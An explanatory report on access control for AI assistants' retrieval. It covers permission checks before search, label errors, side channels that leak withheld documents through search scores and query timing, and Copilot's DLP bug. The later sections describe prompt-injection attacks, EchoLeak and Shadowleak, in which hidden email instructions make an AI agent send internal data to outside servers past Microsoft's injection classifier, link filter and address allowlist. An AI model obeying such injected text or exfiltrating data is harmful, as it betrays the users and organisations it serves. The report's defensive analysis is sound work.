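The zeros are expected, because a program that tests every item before calling the model should admit no forbidden ones. The 200,000 contexts therefore mainly test whether the code meets its specification. The 82% depends on how Liu built the histories, most of which contain rival facts, and does not estimate how often a company's assistant would go wrong. The results do show that selecting items by relevance takes no account of permission, since a contaminated context held about 2.7 forbidden items on average, more than half of its five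 places.

More surprisingly, checking clearance before the search improved recall. On questions about facts that had changed over time, the unchecked search found 97.4% of the evidence when no rival facts were present and 61.6% when there were eight, because facts about other people took up places in the results. With the early check, recall stayed at 97.4% throughout.

Separate memories did badly because each session could read only memories with its own label, whereas Bell–LaPadula allows reading every label that the session's clearance dominates. For example, Ben is allowed to use what he heard in the group during a private session, but a memory confined to that private session doesn't contain it. Separate indexes work only if the software searches every index the user is cleared for.

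The late filter matched the early one here, unlike in the trace of Ben's question, because it fetched 20 items and had only eight competing items to discard. The last piece of relevant evidence ranked 18th in the unchecked search, so it was among the 20 fetched. If the filter had fetched only five items, it would have kept just the permitted ones from the unchecked search's first five, and its recall would have been 0.674. In an index with hundreds of merger papers, a window of 20 would be too small for the same reason.

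Liu also had AI judges examine the model's answers to one question from each history. Without a permission check, the model gave a fact about the wrong person in seven of 9,984 answers, and in none with either version of the design. Seven errors were too few for Liu's planned test to confirm an improvement. Someone auditing only the answers would have noticed almost nothing wrong, even though the system without the check kept showing the model forbidden facts.

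The experiment did not test large indexes. Liu ranked items by matching words, without embeddings or an approximate index. In a separate timing test on a laptop, a successful search of a store with 134 items took a median of 575 milliseconds in the flat version and 815 in the graph version. The guarantee also depends on knowing who is present. When Liu supplied faulty evidence of identity, such as missing or conflicting addresses, a policy of proceeding anyway exposed forbidden items in 11 of 13 opportunities. Three stricter policies exposed none, but they withheld between 11 and 27 of 43 items that people were entitled to see, at least until someone resolved the identities.

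### What the 86.1% counts

The late filter in the memory study exposed nothing to the model, but late filtering did far worse in Rohith Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026), on systems in which several agents search documents. Peiyang Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite that paper in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, to show that fetching first and checking afterwards "exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries".

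The two results count different events. The survey's record of individual results lists the 86.1% as a structural leak rate, based on the unauthorised passages *retrieved*. Any filter applied after the search allows such retrievals, because it can only reject passages that have already been fetched. The late filter in the memory study started from the same ranking as the unchecked search, so forbidden items must have been fetched routinely before it dropped them. Its leak rate would be high if measured at retrieval, even though no forbidden items reached the context.

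It is less clear whether Namboothiri's passages went on to reach a model. The same record lists restricted keywords in answers at rates of 41.3% and 29.5%, and both rates fell to zero when the permission check came first. Restricted text probably reached a model in the runs that produced the two higher rates, but the record does not link those runs to the late filter. The 86.1% is therefore good evidence that forbidden text passes through the search software in most queries, but weak evidence about what users or models see.

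Filtering after the search is still a risk because every component that handles the results before the permission check may receive text above the user's clearance. In Bell's terms, all of these components have to be trusted. They may include a log, a cache, or a reranker, which is a second model that reorders the results and may run on a supplier's servers. If the reranker runs before the check, it processes the merger memo that Ben isn't cleared to see, even though the model that writes his answer never receives it. In a related review of the field, Namboothiri makes permission a precondition for defining what the search may consider.

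### Row-level security and faulty labels

One way to meet that condition is to have the database enforce it. Under row-level security, each passage is a row in a table, and the database adds a permission test to every query. A programmer therefore cannot expose a passage by forgetting to write the test into the application.

Liu and colleagues report that Budigi and Sirigiri used this method to cut leakage between tenants (customers who share one system) from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, removed such leaks by checking attributes, with negligible slowdown. Before that, according to the survey, 80% of their attempts to reach another tenant's data returned at least one forbidden passage. The first result is weak evidence, because 0.2% is only two queries in 1,000, and seeing no leaks in 1,000 is statistically compatible with a true rate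 of up to about 0.3%. The better reason to trust row-level security is that the database applies the test to every query. Keeping tenants apart is also an easy case, since they usually share no documents and none outranks another.

The database can enforce only the labels it has. Liu and colleagues stored 192 Wikipedia and scientific documents with access rules, then removed or changed some of the labels. With clean labels, no forbidden document reached any of the four small language models they tested. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the software treated unlabelled documents as open, 12.5% of the forbidden documents got through, and the models copied passages of at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from nearly all of those. Treating unlabelled documents as closed stopped the leak but lowered answer quality somewhat. Across the four models, a score for overlap with the correct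 answer, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.250–0.369 to 0.226–0.349. Wrong labels also let 12.5% of the forbidden documents through, and no default setting would have caught them, because a Secret file marked Internal looks like any other Internal file.

Some searches also follow links, for instance from a passage about a supplier to everything else that mentions the supplier. A permitted passage can lead to a forbidden one, so the software must repeat the check at every step. The survey found that defences for these searches remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are randomly corrupted.

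The survey's evidence does not favour letting a language model judge who should see what when labels are missing or unreliable. ARBITER, a filter by Lorenzo and colleagues that uses a model to apply users' roles, was right for 85% of 389 queries. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrongful blocks and wrongful passes, was 0.89, against 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed filter. Byun and colleagues built a filter to stop confidential questions from reaching outside models. It caught 99% of those that resembled the expected kind, but 74% when users left out the project's name. Users often leave out names, and someone trying to get past the filter would do so deliberately.

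*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) proposes that models only help people write, analyse and review access policies, while deterministic code outside the model makes each decision. Similarly, a model could suggest labels for old files, which a person would check before the database enforced them. The model's mistakes would then be in the labels, where someone could find and correct them, and the same user would get the same decision each time.

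### Tables and mixed documents

Even a correct label can be attached to too large a unit. Suppose the company keeps a payroll spreadsheet with a row for each employee and columns for salary and for the bonus that some of them will receive if the merger goes ahead. Labeled as one document, the spreadsheet needs the join of the labels of everything in it, which is Secret {Merger, HR}. Ben, who handles salaries, could not open it with that label, but a label low enough to give him access would also let him read the bonuses.

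*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends splitting the access check for tabular data such as payroll records into three. Entity scope determines whether the user may ask about a particular employee, data scope determines whether the user's role may draw on payroll data, and field scope determines which columns the software must hide. A document's label exists before anyone searches, but the software can run these three checks only after someone asks a question, because it first has to work out which employee and which table the question is about.

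An assistant can leak restricted information by asking what a question refers to. If Ben asks about "Heron" and the assistant asks whether he means Heron Ltd or Project Heron, he learns that Project Heron exists. The permission check must therefore run both before the assistant offers a choice of names and before it queries the table. A question may also be only partly permitted. When Ben asks how the salary budget compares with the merger bonuses, the assistant can refuse, ask him to narrow the question, or answer the part about salaries and explain what it left out. The last option is the most helpful, but the explanation confirms that the bonuses exist.

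Labeling every cell does not determine what label a calculation should have. Under the join rule, an average of salaries is as sensitive as the most sensitive salary in it, whether it covers 500 people or two. That label is too strict for the average of 500, which reveals almost nothing about any one person, but it is right for the average of two. If Ben earns 50,000 and the average for him and a colleague is 56,000, anyone who knows both figures can work out that the colleague earns 62,000.

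Prose has the same problem, and less structure to help solve it. If someone adds a paragraph about the merger to the pay review, the join of the labels for the whole document rises to Secret {Merger, HR}, and Ben can no longer see the date of the pay rises. Labelling each passage separately would let him read the timetable. But indexing programs often split documents by length, and a passage that includes both the timetable and part of the new paragraph would still need the higher label. Someone also has to assign the labels. People who write classified documents in the US government mark each paragraph as they write, but a company file usually has only the permissions of its folder.

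Finer labels don't protect facts that become sensitive only in combination. The name of a visiting bank, a run of late meetings and a trip to a competitor's home town may each be labeled Internal, but together they reveal a merger. The join of three Internal labels is still Internal, so any of the filters will let all three passages through.

### After the search

Even with perfect labels, a read filter controls only what enters the agent's context, not what the agent does with it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes this gap in workplace assistants, where software checks access when the agent retrieves a document but doesn't check the output, which several people may see.

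Liu's rule closes part of the gap because it checks the clearance of everyone who will see the reply, but Liu does not address the agent's other actions. If a prompt injection makes Ana's agent email the merger memo to an outsider, the memo has already passed the read filter, so the *-property has to block the message.

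## What a shared search index reveals about documents it withholds

A search engine can withhold every forbidden document from a user and still leak words in them. Most keyword search engines rank results partly by how rare each search word is across the whole index, including documents the user may not read. The scores a user sees therefore depend partly on the withheld documents. The problem also affects AI assistants, because many retrieval systems use keyword ranking alongside embeddings.

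### How a hidden document changes a visible score

The usual measure of rarity is inverse document frequency. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two closely related search engines, compute it for a word t as:

idf(t) = log(1 + (N − df(t) + 0.5) / (df(t) + 0.5)),

where N is the number of documents in the index and df(t) is the number that contain t. The engine multiplies this by a factor for how often the word occurs in a particular document and how long that document is, then adds up the results for all the words in the query.

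Suppose the index holds 1,000 documents. Ben overhears "Heron", the code name of the merger, and types it into a note of his own. He then searches for it, and the engine returns only his note. The table shows how the word's idf (using natural logarithms) depends on documents he cannot see, with everything else unchanged.

| Hidden documents containing "Heron" | df | idf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.50 |
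| 1 | 2 | 5.99 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 11 | 4.47 |

One hidden memo that uses the same word lowers the score of Ben's note by about 8%. Anyone who knows how the word scores when no other document uses it can tell that others do, and roughly how many.

A filter applied after the search doesn't stop this leak, because no forbidden text reaches Ben. But the word count, like the index, needs a label that dominates every document's. Ben reads that count whenever he sees a score, which breaks Bell–LaPadula's rule against reading above his clearance. The system also fails Goguen and Meseguer's test of noninterference, because removing the memo would change what Ben sees.

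Even when the scores are hidden, the order of the results can reveal something about withheld documents. Suppose Ben searches for "Heron parking" and has one short note about each. The note with the word that is rarer in the shared index comes first. Enough hidden papers about Heron will make "Heron" the more common word and push the Heron note into second place. When an assistant passes only the top few passages to its language model, hidden documents can influence which permitted passages reach the model.

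Büttcher and Clarke described this leak on shared computers in their 2005 paper, *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*. They called a search result inconsistent with a user's view if any aspect of it, even the order, depended on files the user could not read. In their example, an industrial spy tracks how many files mention certain chemical compounds and works out which ones a company is using in a new process. They calculated that, for a word in 11,000 files, a user could tell from the order of results alone that the count was between 10,990 and 11,111. Apple's Spotlight kept one index for all users of a machine, and they suspected it had this problem, but they did not know its ranking formula.

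Twelve years later, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*, Wang, Grubbs and colleagues confirmed the leak on three live services: GitHub, the hosted database Orchestrate.io, and Xen.do, which searches a customer's email and cloud accounts together. They used test documents they had planted themselves. On GitHub, they tested for 50 long random words that were in a private document and 50 that were not, and correctly determined whether each word was present in all 50 repetitions. Short strings were much less informative, because some other GitHub user had nearly always stored them. False alarms fell below 0.5% only for strings of nine characters or more. A company's own index holds far fewer documents, so a short code name would probably be easier to detect.

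### From guessing words to recovering text

These attacks required the user to guess a word and then test it, which gave some protection to passwords and unfamiliar names. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, showed that the protection disappears when the search engine offers richer kinds of query. They tested Elasticsearch, OpenSearch and the database PostgreSQL on their own machines. (Espiritu works for MongoDB, which makes a competing database.)

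The additional leak in the two search engines comes from autocomplete. When a user types the beginning of a word, the engine looks up indexed words that start with those letters and includes their rarity in the score. The lookup includes words that occur only in hidden documents, so the score depends on whether any of those words start that way. An optional index for search-as-you-type also stores runs of up to four consecutive words. Scores leak those runs in the same way, including the order of the words.

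The hidden documents in the main experiment were emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, a public collection that researchers often use. From 1,000 emails, Espiritu and Cash recovered all 10,179 distinct words and all 76,809 four-word runs without error. The recovery took six hours and about 32 million queries. In a smaller test with ten emails, they joined the runs into long passages that were incomplete but easy to understand. One contained the login name and password for an internet account.

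These conditions favoured the attacker, who could add documents and see scores on a single index that nobody else was changing. Large services split an index into shards, each with its own word counts, and those counts change as people work. Wang and colleagues had found ways around both problems on live services, but nobody has shown that an attacker could recover whole passages from a split, changing index.

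PostgreSQL leaks information through query times instead of scores. Its row-level security returns only permitted rows, but to save time, the database sometimes uses an index to find rows that match a user's query before it checks permission. It allows this for simple comparisons, such as "equals" and "less than", which have no visible side effects. Checking permission on a hidden row still takes time, so a query that matches one takes slightly longer than a query that matches nothing. The database checks permission on every query, as the case for row-level security requires, but it may do so too late to hide that a row exists.

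On a test table of a million patients at 10,000 clinics, Espiritu and Cash logged in as a doctor from one clinic and recovered 99.99% of the social security numbers in two and a half hours. In a separate test on 100,000 patients, they started from the list of values in each column and matched the values into complete rows without error in about 1.3 hours.

The signal's strength depended on how the administrator had written the access rule. When the rule looked up the doctor's clinic in another table, a single measurement on an idle server was almost always right. When it read the clinic from the login session, a single measurement was right 73% of the time, and eight repetitions raised this to 96%. On a very busy server, eight repetitions gave only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

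Ben could not do any of this by typing questions to an assistant that answers in prose, because he sees no scores, cannot time the database precisely, and would need millions of questions. An agent that can call the search engine directly is much better placed, since it can choose its queries freely, send them quickly and read the scores. An attacker could exploit that access through a prompt injection. The software around the model should therefore strip scores from search results and limit the kinds and number of queries the agent may send. Espiritu and Cash leave open how much an attacker could recover through an application that permits only fixed kinds of query.

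### What the vendors did, and the proposed fixes

Espiritu and Cash notified all three projects on January 25, 2026, and all had acknowledged the report by February 9. Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, said it considered the problem low priority. It had already disclosed part of the problem in *Security limitations*, which warns that scores ignore access rules, and that a restricted user could learn which terms exist only in hidden documents and count the documents containing them. The warning does not cover recovering whole passages. Elastic treats this leak as a limitation of the design, but Vulners, a catalogue of software flaws, lists a similar leak caused by an old Elasticsearch bug as a vulnerability of medium severity. That bug could reveal the existence of hidden documents in certain searches.

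In 2017, Xen.do responded immediately by removing scores from its replies, which stops the simplest form of the attack but leaves the order of results visible. GitHub forwarded the report to Elastic, which suggested giving each customer a separate index, turning off ranking, or keeping sensitive terms out of the fields used for ranking.

Wang and colleagues preferred to take the word counts from public documents, so that no private document affects a score. To see whether this harms search, they ranked a standard test collection using word counts from the Enron emails. With BM25, a common ranking formula, the share of relevant documents among the first five results fell from 0.44 to 0.43. They tested only ordinary English text, and the loss might be larger for documents that use a company's internal jargon.

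Public counts do not stop the autocomplete leak, because a hidden word that matches the typed letters still adds to the score, whatever its count. Espiritu and Cash propose that the engine consider only words from documents the user may read, or leave rarity out of autocomplete scores. For PostgreSQL, they sorted each index by clinic first and rewrote the access rule so that the database could use this order. With both changes, a doctor's query never touched another clinic's rows, and the timing test did no better than guessing. Neither change alone reduced the leak. The fix suits access rules that depend on one column, such as the clinic, but may not work when the set of permitted readers differs from row to row.

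### Building the access rule into the embeddings

Plain vector search has no equivalent of the word count, because the similarity between a question and a passage depends only on their two embeddings. A hidden memo therefore cannot change the score of a visible one. For companies that do not trust the firm running their vector database, some recent schemes build the access rule into the embeddings, an approach called geometric access control.

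A trusted server holds a secret transformation for each access policy, such as a rotation of the embedding space. It applies the policy's transformation to each document's embedding before storing it in the outside database. When a user asks a question, the server transforms the question's embedding using a policy that the user is authorised under. Applying the same rotation to the question and a document leaves the angle between them unchanged, so documents under the same policy keep their ranking. A document under another policy has been rotated differently, so it looks unrelated to the question even if it is about the same thing.

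Another version adds an anchor, a set of extra coordinates that point in a different direction for each policy. If the embeddings have length 1 and the anchor has length M, the similarity scores are:

same policy: (s + M²) / (1 + M²)
different policies: s′ / (1 + M²),

where s and s′ are the similarities without the anchor and lie between −1 and 1. The worst match under the same policy has the numerator M² − 1, and the best match under a different one has the numerator 1. If M² is greater than 2, every permitted passage therefore ranks above every forbidden one.

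In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested three published methods, plus a combination of two of them, with nine policies and 3,600 medical documents. Without access control, every query returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86% of the passages returned were forbidden. With any of the methods, no query returned a forbidden passage. They then tested what else the transformed embeddings concealed. In the table, a pair is an original embedding and its transformed version, and an attack succeeds if it reproduces at least 80% of the correct top ten results.

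| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep other policies' documents out of the results | Achieved in every test |
| Hide the original embeddings | Failed once an attacker had 200 to 400 pairs |
| Stop unauthorised users from forging queries | Failed once an attacker had 200 to 1,800 pairs |
| Hide which documents share a policy | Failed without any pairs |

The first of these failures matters because other researchers have reconstructed text from embeddings. However, an attacker would normally have to collude with the database provider to get pairs for a forbidden policy, and forging a query also requires a way to submit it that bypasses the trusted server. Nouyep and colleagues present both results as a test of how much protection remains under those conditions.

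The last failure is more worrying because the provider needs only the embeddings it already stores. A standard clustering program sorted them by policy almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The score was about 0.001 with untransformed embeddings. The provider could count the documents under each policy and notice a new group forming, for example when a company opens a merger file, but it would not know what the group was about.

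Stronger encryption does not necessarily hide such patterns. Zhang, He and colleagues studied a server that cannot read the records, embeddings or questions but can see which records each question retrieves (*More Than You Expect!*, 2026). Because records on the same topic tend to be retrieved together, they could start with the topics of 1% of the records and infer the topics of those they saw retrieved, with accuracy ranging from 27.8% to 84.3% across four datasets.

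### Refusals and second versions

A refusal can also leak information, since telling Ben that he is not cleared for the Heron merger memo confirms that the memo exists. Elastic documents a minor case of this, in which some requests return a "not found" error when an index does not exist, even if the user has no right to know whether it does. A different error therefore suggests that the index exists.

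For reading, the remedy is to give the same reply, after the same delay, whether the document is forbidden or absent. The assistant could tell Ben that it found nothing he can read on the subject. The software also has to withhold the memo's title from the language model, because the model's answer may hint at the memo if the title is in its input. However, Ben then cannot tell whether the document doesn't exist or he lacks permission to read it, so he does not know whether to ask for access. A company could reasonably refuse requests for payroll files openly, since everyone knows they exist, and use the uniform reply for documents about the merger.

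Writing is harder. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to create a project record called "Heron" for an office move, and a secret record with that name already exists. If the database rejects the name, Ben learns that someone has used it. If it accepts the name and overwrites the old record, it destroys the merger team's data. Designers of multilevel databases answered this with polyinstantiation, which means storing several versions of the same record under different labels. The label becomes part of what identifies the record:

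| Name | Label | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | Internal {} | Office move |
| Heron | Secret {Merger} | Merger |

Ben sees only the first row, and Ana sees both. A company can also use the method deliberately by writing a harmless cover story for staff who would otherwise notice a gap.

A cover story leaves the database with records that contradict each other. A person who knows about the cover story can allow for it, but a language model that retrieves both versions for Ana may combine them or repeat the false one. The search software could pass on only the version with the highest label she may read, but that fails if one version is labeled Secret {Merger} and another Secret {HR}, because neither label dominates the other.

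### What separate indexes or statistics cost

The straightforward way to fix the ranking leak is to make everything Ben sees depend only on documents he may read. Espiritu and Cash conclude that separate indexes do this and close the leak completely, including the leak through timing. They also note that companies share one index to avoid the overhead of many.

That overhead is largest with one index per user. Büttcher and Clarke observed that everyone can read about half the files on a typical Unix system, so each of those files would have an entry in every index. The indexes could easily take up more space than the files, and making one private file public would mean updating every index. Elastic told Wang and colleagues that even one index per customer could be too expensive for a large service. Small indexes can also rank results badly, since a few documents give a poor estimate of how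 rare a word is.

Keeping one index per label avoids the copying, but each new category adds more indexes. *Security Aware Partitioning for Efficient File System Search* (Parker-Wood, Strong and colleagues, 2010) reported that dividing an index along security lines gave excellent search performance, and that the work of building the index grew only in proportion to its size.

A company can also keep one index and separate only the statistics. If every document has exactly one label, the engine can store the number of documents containing each word under each label, then add up the counts for the labels that a user's clearance dominates. If "Heron" occurs in one Internal {} document and 40 Secret {Merger} documents, Ben's ranking uses a count of 1 and Ana's uses 41. The engine has to separate the total number of documents and their average length in the same way. The example company would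 store up to 12 counts per word, one for each possible label.

With reader sets there may be nearly as many labels as documents, so computing the counts at search time is more practical. Büttcher and Clarke built a system that does this by removing forbidden entries from the index's word lists before ranking. On 528,155 documents, their optimised version was 12–17% slower than filtering the results after ranking when the user could read everything. When the user could read only 10% of the files, it was 20–39% faster because it had fewer documents to score. It also needed about 32 megabytes of memory per million files.

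That is a minor drawback for most company assistants, but search time may still depend on how many hidden entries the software has to skip. Documents whose existence is secret, such as the merger file, are therefore safer in a separate index.

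## Two failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot: one of reading, one of writing

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. Its chat window, Copilot Chat, uses the user's emails and files to answer questions. Copilot has 15 million paid seats, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In early 2026, Copilot summarised emails that its customers' policies had placed off limits. A year earlier, researchers had found that an email from a stranger could make it send internal data out of the company.

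### How labels govern Copilot

A company that uses Microsoft's sensitivity labels defines its own, such as Public, General, Confidential and Highly Confidential, and ranks them by priority. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, each document or email can carry only one label. Some labels only mark the item, while others also encrypt it and specify who may open it and what they may do with it. Users have no clearance for the software to compare with a label. Their read access depends on the permissions on the file or mailbox and, for encrypted items, on the rights they hold.

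Copilot works with the permissions of the user who typed the prompt, so it has that user's clearance. Before Copilot can summarize an encrypted item, Microsoft also requires the user to have the VIEW right, to open the item, and the EXTRACT right, to copy text from it. A user with only VIEW can get a link to the item but no summary. The Bell–LaPadula model has no equivalent of EXTRACT and relies on the *-property to limit where a copy may go. Withholding EXTRACT prevents the copy, which helps if nobody checks where Copilot's answer goes.

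Administrators can also restrict Copilot without restricting the user. In November 2024, Microsoft introduced a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from processing items with specified labels. Copilot may still cite such an item, but it does not open the contents. In Microsoft's example, a fictional company called Contoso excludes Highly Confidential and Personal items and lets Copilot use Confidential ones. The policy sets a ceiling on what the agent can read, though Contoso's ceiling is not a single level. Microsoft suggests ranking Personal among the least restrictive labels, so excluding it while allowing Confidential treats Personal as a category that Copilot is not cleared for.

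These controls vary between products. Channel Agent, an assistant for group channels in Teams, checks whether the person asking has the EXTRACT right, but does not check the other channel members. Microsoft acknowledges that the agent may therefore summarise a document that some members cannot open. Microsoft warns the person asking and lets administrators turn the agent off. The DLP policy does not apply to this agent.

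### Highest priority compared with a true join

When Copilot drafts a document or email from labelled files, the new item inherits a label and its encryption. If the sources have different labels, Copilot uses the one with the highest priority. In Microsoft's example, a proposal based on a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief on competitors becomes Highly Confidential. Microsoft uses the same rule in Copilot Cowork, a newer agent that carries out long tasks across several apps.

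The highest-priority label is the join only if the labels are nested, meaning anyone who can open items under a higher label can also open items under every lower one. Labels for separate teams are not nested. Suppose the example company has a label for merger papers, which only Ana and Dev can open, and a lower-priority label for HR papers, which only Ana and Ben can open. Ana asks Copilot to draft a briefing from the merger memo and the pay review. The briefing inherits the merger label, so Dev can open it and see material from the pay review, which he is not cleared to read. If the briefing carried the join, Secret {Merger, HR}, only Ana could open it.

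Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* says that new content gets at least as much protection as its most sensitive source. The briefing in the example is as well protected as the merger memo, but the pay review loses protection. The same guidance calls the inherited label "the most restrictive", whereas *Learn about sensitivity labels* says the highest-priority label is only "typically" the most restrictive. Administrators set the priority order by moving labels up and down a list, and that order need not match who can open files with each label.

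The company could create a separate label for items that combine merger and HR material, but Copilot chooses among the labels on the sources, so Ana would have to apply the combined one herself. A label for every combination of three levels and eight categories would mean 768 labels, and Microsoft supports at most 500 that encrypt items for specified users. Microsoft also finds that labelling works noticeably less well when users have more than five main labels, or more than five sublabels under any of them.

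Copilot refuses to add text when it cannot apply the inherited label, for instance because the destination is read-only or the company has not made that label available to the user. But once the label is applied, the user can replace it, and can also remove it unless the company makes labels mandatory. By default, the user must give a reason for choosing a lower-priority label, and administrators can read the reason later. This requirement does not cover a switch between two sublabels of the same parent, so a user with the right to change the label could move a document from a Confidential sublabel for HR to one for everybody without explaining why. Bell and LaPadula would have called this declassification and reserved it for someone with special authority.

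Inheritance also depends on Copilot recognising the sources' labels. It does not recognise labels on Teams chats or on data that plugins bring in from other systems, and a document does not inherit the label of the site that holds it. In Copilot Chat, the latest answer shows the highest-priority label among the data used in that chat. This resembles a high-water mark, but Microsoft says the displayed label is meant to educate the user.

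### CW1226324: labelled emails in two folders

CW1226324 is Microsoft's number for the incident in which Copilot Chat did not follow the DLP policy. The dates of the reports and the fix come from Office365ITPros, the date of the first press report from VentureBeat, and the last entry from TechInformed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the problem |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues an advisory to administrators |
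| 10 February | Microsoft reports that a fix is rolling out |
| 18 February | The news site BleepingComputer makes the problem public |
| 20 February | Microsoft says the fix has reached most affected environments |

According to the advisory, a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft did not explain the error further or disclose when it began or how many customers and emails it affected. VentureBeat describes a four-week exposure starting on 21 January, the date of the first reports. The error may have begun earlier, and some customers had the fix before the four weeks ended.

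The Office365ITPros article describes a test of the policy after the fix arrived, using a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The person asking had written the email, so this refusal revealed nothing new to them.

Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* includes Microsoft's statement that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Microsoft also said its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the emails.

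The published facts support the claim about access. Copilot summarized the user's own emails, from the user's own mailbox, for that user. England's National Health Service, which had posted the notice on its staff support site, told the BBC much the same. According to TahawulTech, the service said that the contents of any processed emails would remain with their creators and that the error had not exposed patient information.

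The claim that policies remained intact is weaker. Customers' settings had not changed, but the software did not apply them to two folders. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues that the user's clearance was irrelevant because the policy concerned what the AI could process. Bell's current level is likewise separate from the user's clearance. An administrator who excludes Confidential emails in effect sets Copilot's current level below Confidential, so when Copilot processed those emails, it read above its own level, though not above the user's.

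The EXTRACT check could not have caught the mistake. Microsoft always gives the EXTRACT right to the person who encrypts an item, so Copilot can use anything its user has encrypted. Protection of a user's own drafts and sent mail therefore depended on the DLP policy.

### Why restrict the assistant as well as the user

Contoso wants to keep some emails from Ana's assistant, even though she may read them and the assistant works only for her. This is meant to keep private information, including data covered by European privacy law, out of summaries. A summary is a new copy of the information, and it can spread further than the original. Microsoft stores Copilot's prompts and answers in the user's mailbox, where investigators at the user's company can search them. Ana might also ask for a summary of her week and forward it to Ben without noticing that one sentence came from a draft about the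 merger. She knows the draft is secret when she opens it, but a sentence from it is easy to miss in a paragraph of routine news.

Ana is also much less likely than a language model to obey an instruction hidden in an email. A prompt injection might get Copilot to reveal any document it can read for her. Excluding the most sensitive items from Copilot limits the damage from an unforeseen attack, while Ana keeps her own access to them.

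Such a rule is useful only if the software applies it every time, as a reference monitor should. Microsoft's checks depended on where an item was stored and which app requested it. Until spring 2026, the policy covered files stored in Microsoft's cloud but not files stored on a laptop. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains that the service looked up a file's label through its cloud address, which a local file does not have. Office apps now pass the label to the service directly. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) quotes Microsoft documentation stating that Copilot can still use labelled content in Teams and Copilot Chat when it cannot use that content in certain Office apps.

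VentureBeat recommends that companies place labelled test messages in selected folders every month and check that Copilot cannot retrieve them. This test would have exposed the error if the folders had included Sent Items or Drafts. VentureBeat also recommends Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that hides whole SharePoint sites (shared online file stores) from Copilot, as protection against coding errors and injected instructions. That setting would not have helped here because the emails were in mailboxes.

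### EchoLeak: a write to an outside server

Aim Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, found EchoLeak in January 2025 after about three months of analysing Copilot's behaviour. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the final fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to May. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so the evidence that the flaw worked comes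 from the researchers' own tests.

The attacker only had to send an employee an email that looked like normal business. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the search could bring that email into the context alongside internal material. Copilot followed instructions in the email and put internal data into its answer, in a form that made the employee's app automatically send a request containing the data to an outside server. The employee had to use Copilot, but did not have to open the email or click on anything.

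Suppose the employee was Ana and the internal material was the merger memo. Copilot could read the stranger's email because Bell–LaPadula allows reading down, and it could read the memo because Ana is cleared for it. It could also answer Ana privately. But her app violated the *-property when, while displaying the answer, it sent data from a context labelled Secret {Merger} to a server with no clearance. A monitor that checked only the clearance of the person reading the answer would have missed this, so the check has to cover every request the app makes when displaying an answer.

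Microsoft had several defences, including a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter for outside links, and a list of web addresses from which the app could load content. The researchers got past all of them. The address list came closest to the *-property because it restricted destinations, but it applied the same restriction to all data, however sensitive. It also included a Microsoft service that could relay a request to a server that was not on the list. Under Denning's theory, a sensitive document's label would have stayed with its data through the relay, and the transfer from the Microsoft service to the unlisted server would have failed the check.

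Aim called the flaw an "LLM scope violation", which Goldman explains as tricking a model into accessing or exposing data beyond its authority. Under Bell–LaPadula, only the exposure was a violation, because Ana could read every document that Copilot read. Reddy and Gujral match the outgoing steps to a US government security control called information flow enforcement, which also places the failure on the writing side.

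ChatGPT's Deep Research agent had the same weakness as Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, an attack on the agent when it had access to a user's Gmail account. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit an outside URL containing their contents. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, so the user's company might have seen nothing unusual on its own network. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025.

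Applying the *-property strictly would make Copilot less useful, because once it had read any internal document, it could not search the public web or load an outside picture for the rest of that conversation. Microsoft has a narrower rule in preview, which blocks web searches when the user's prompt contains something like a card or passport number. The rule checks only what the user types, so if the prompt contained no such data, the rule would not stop Copilot from composing a search query from a retrieved memo, whatever the memo's label.

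### Keeping the stranger's email out

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the basic design flaw was letting agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". That flaw falls under Biba's integrity rules rather than Bell–LaPadula.

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the model's input. One method they suggest is to put markers around outside text and instruct the model not to obey it, but this still relies on the model following that instruction.

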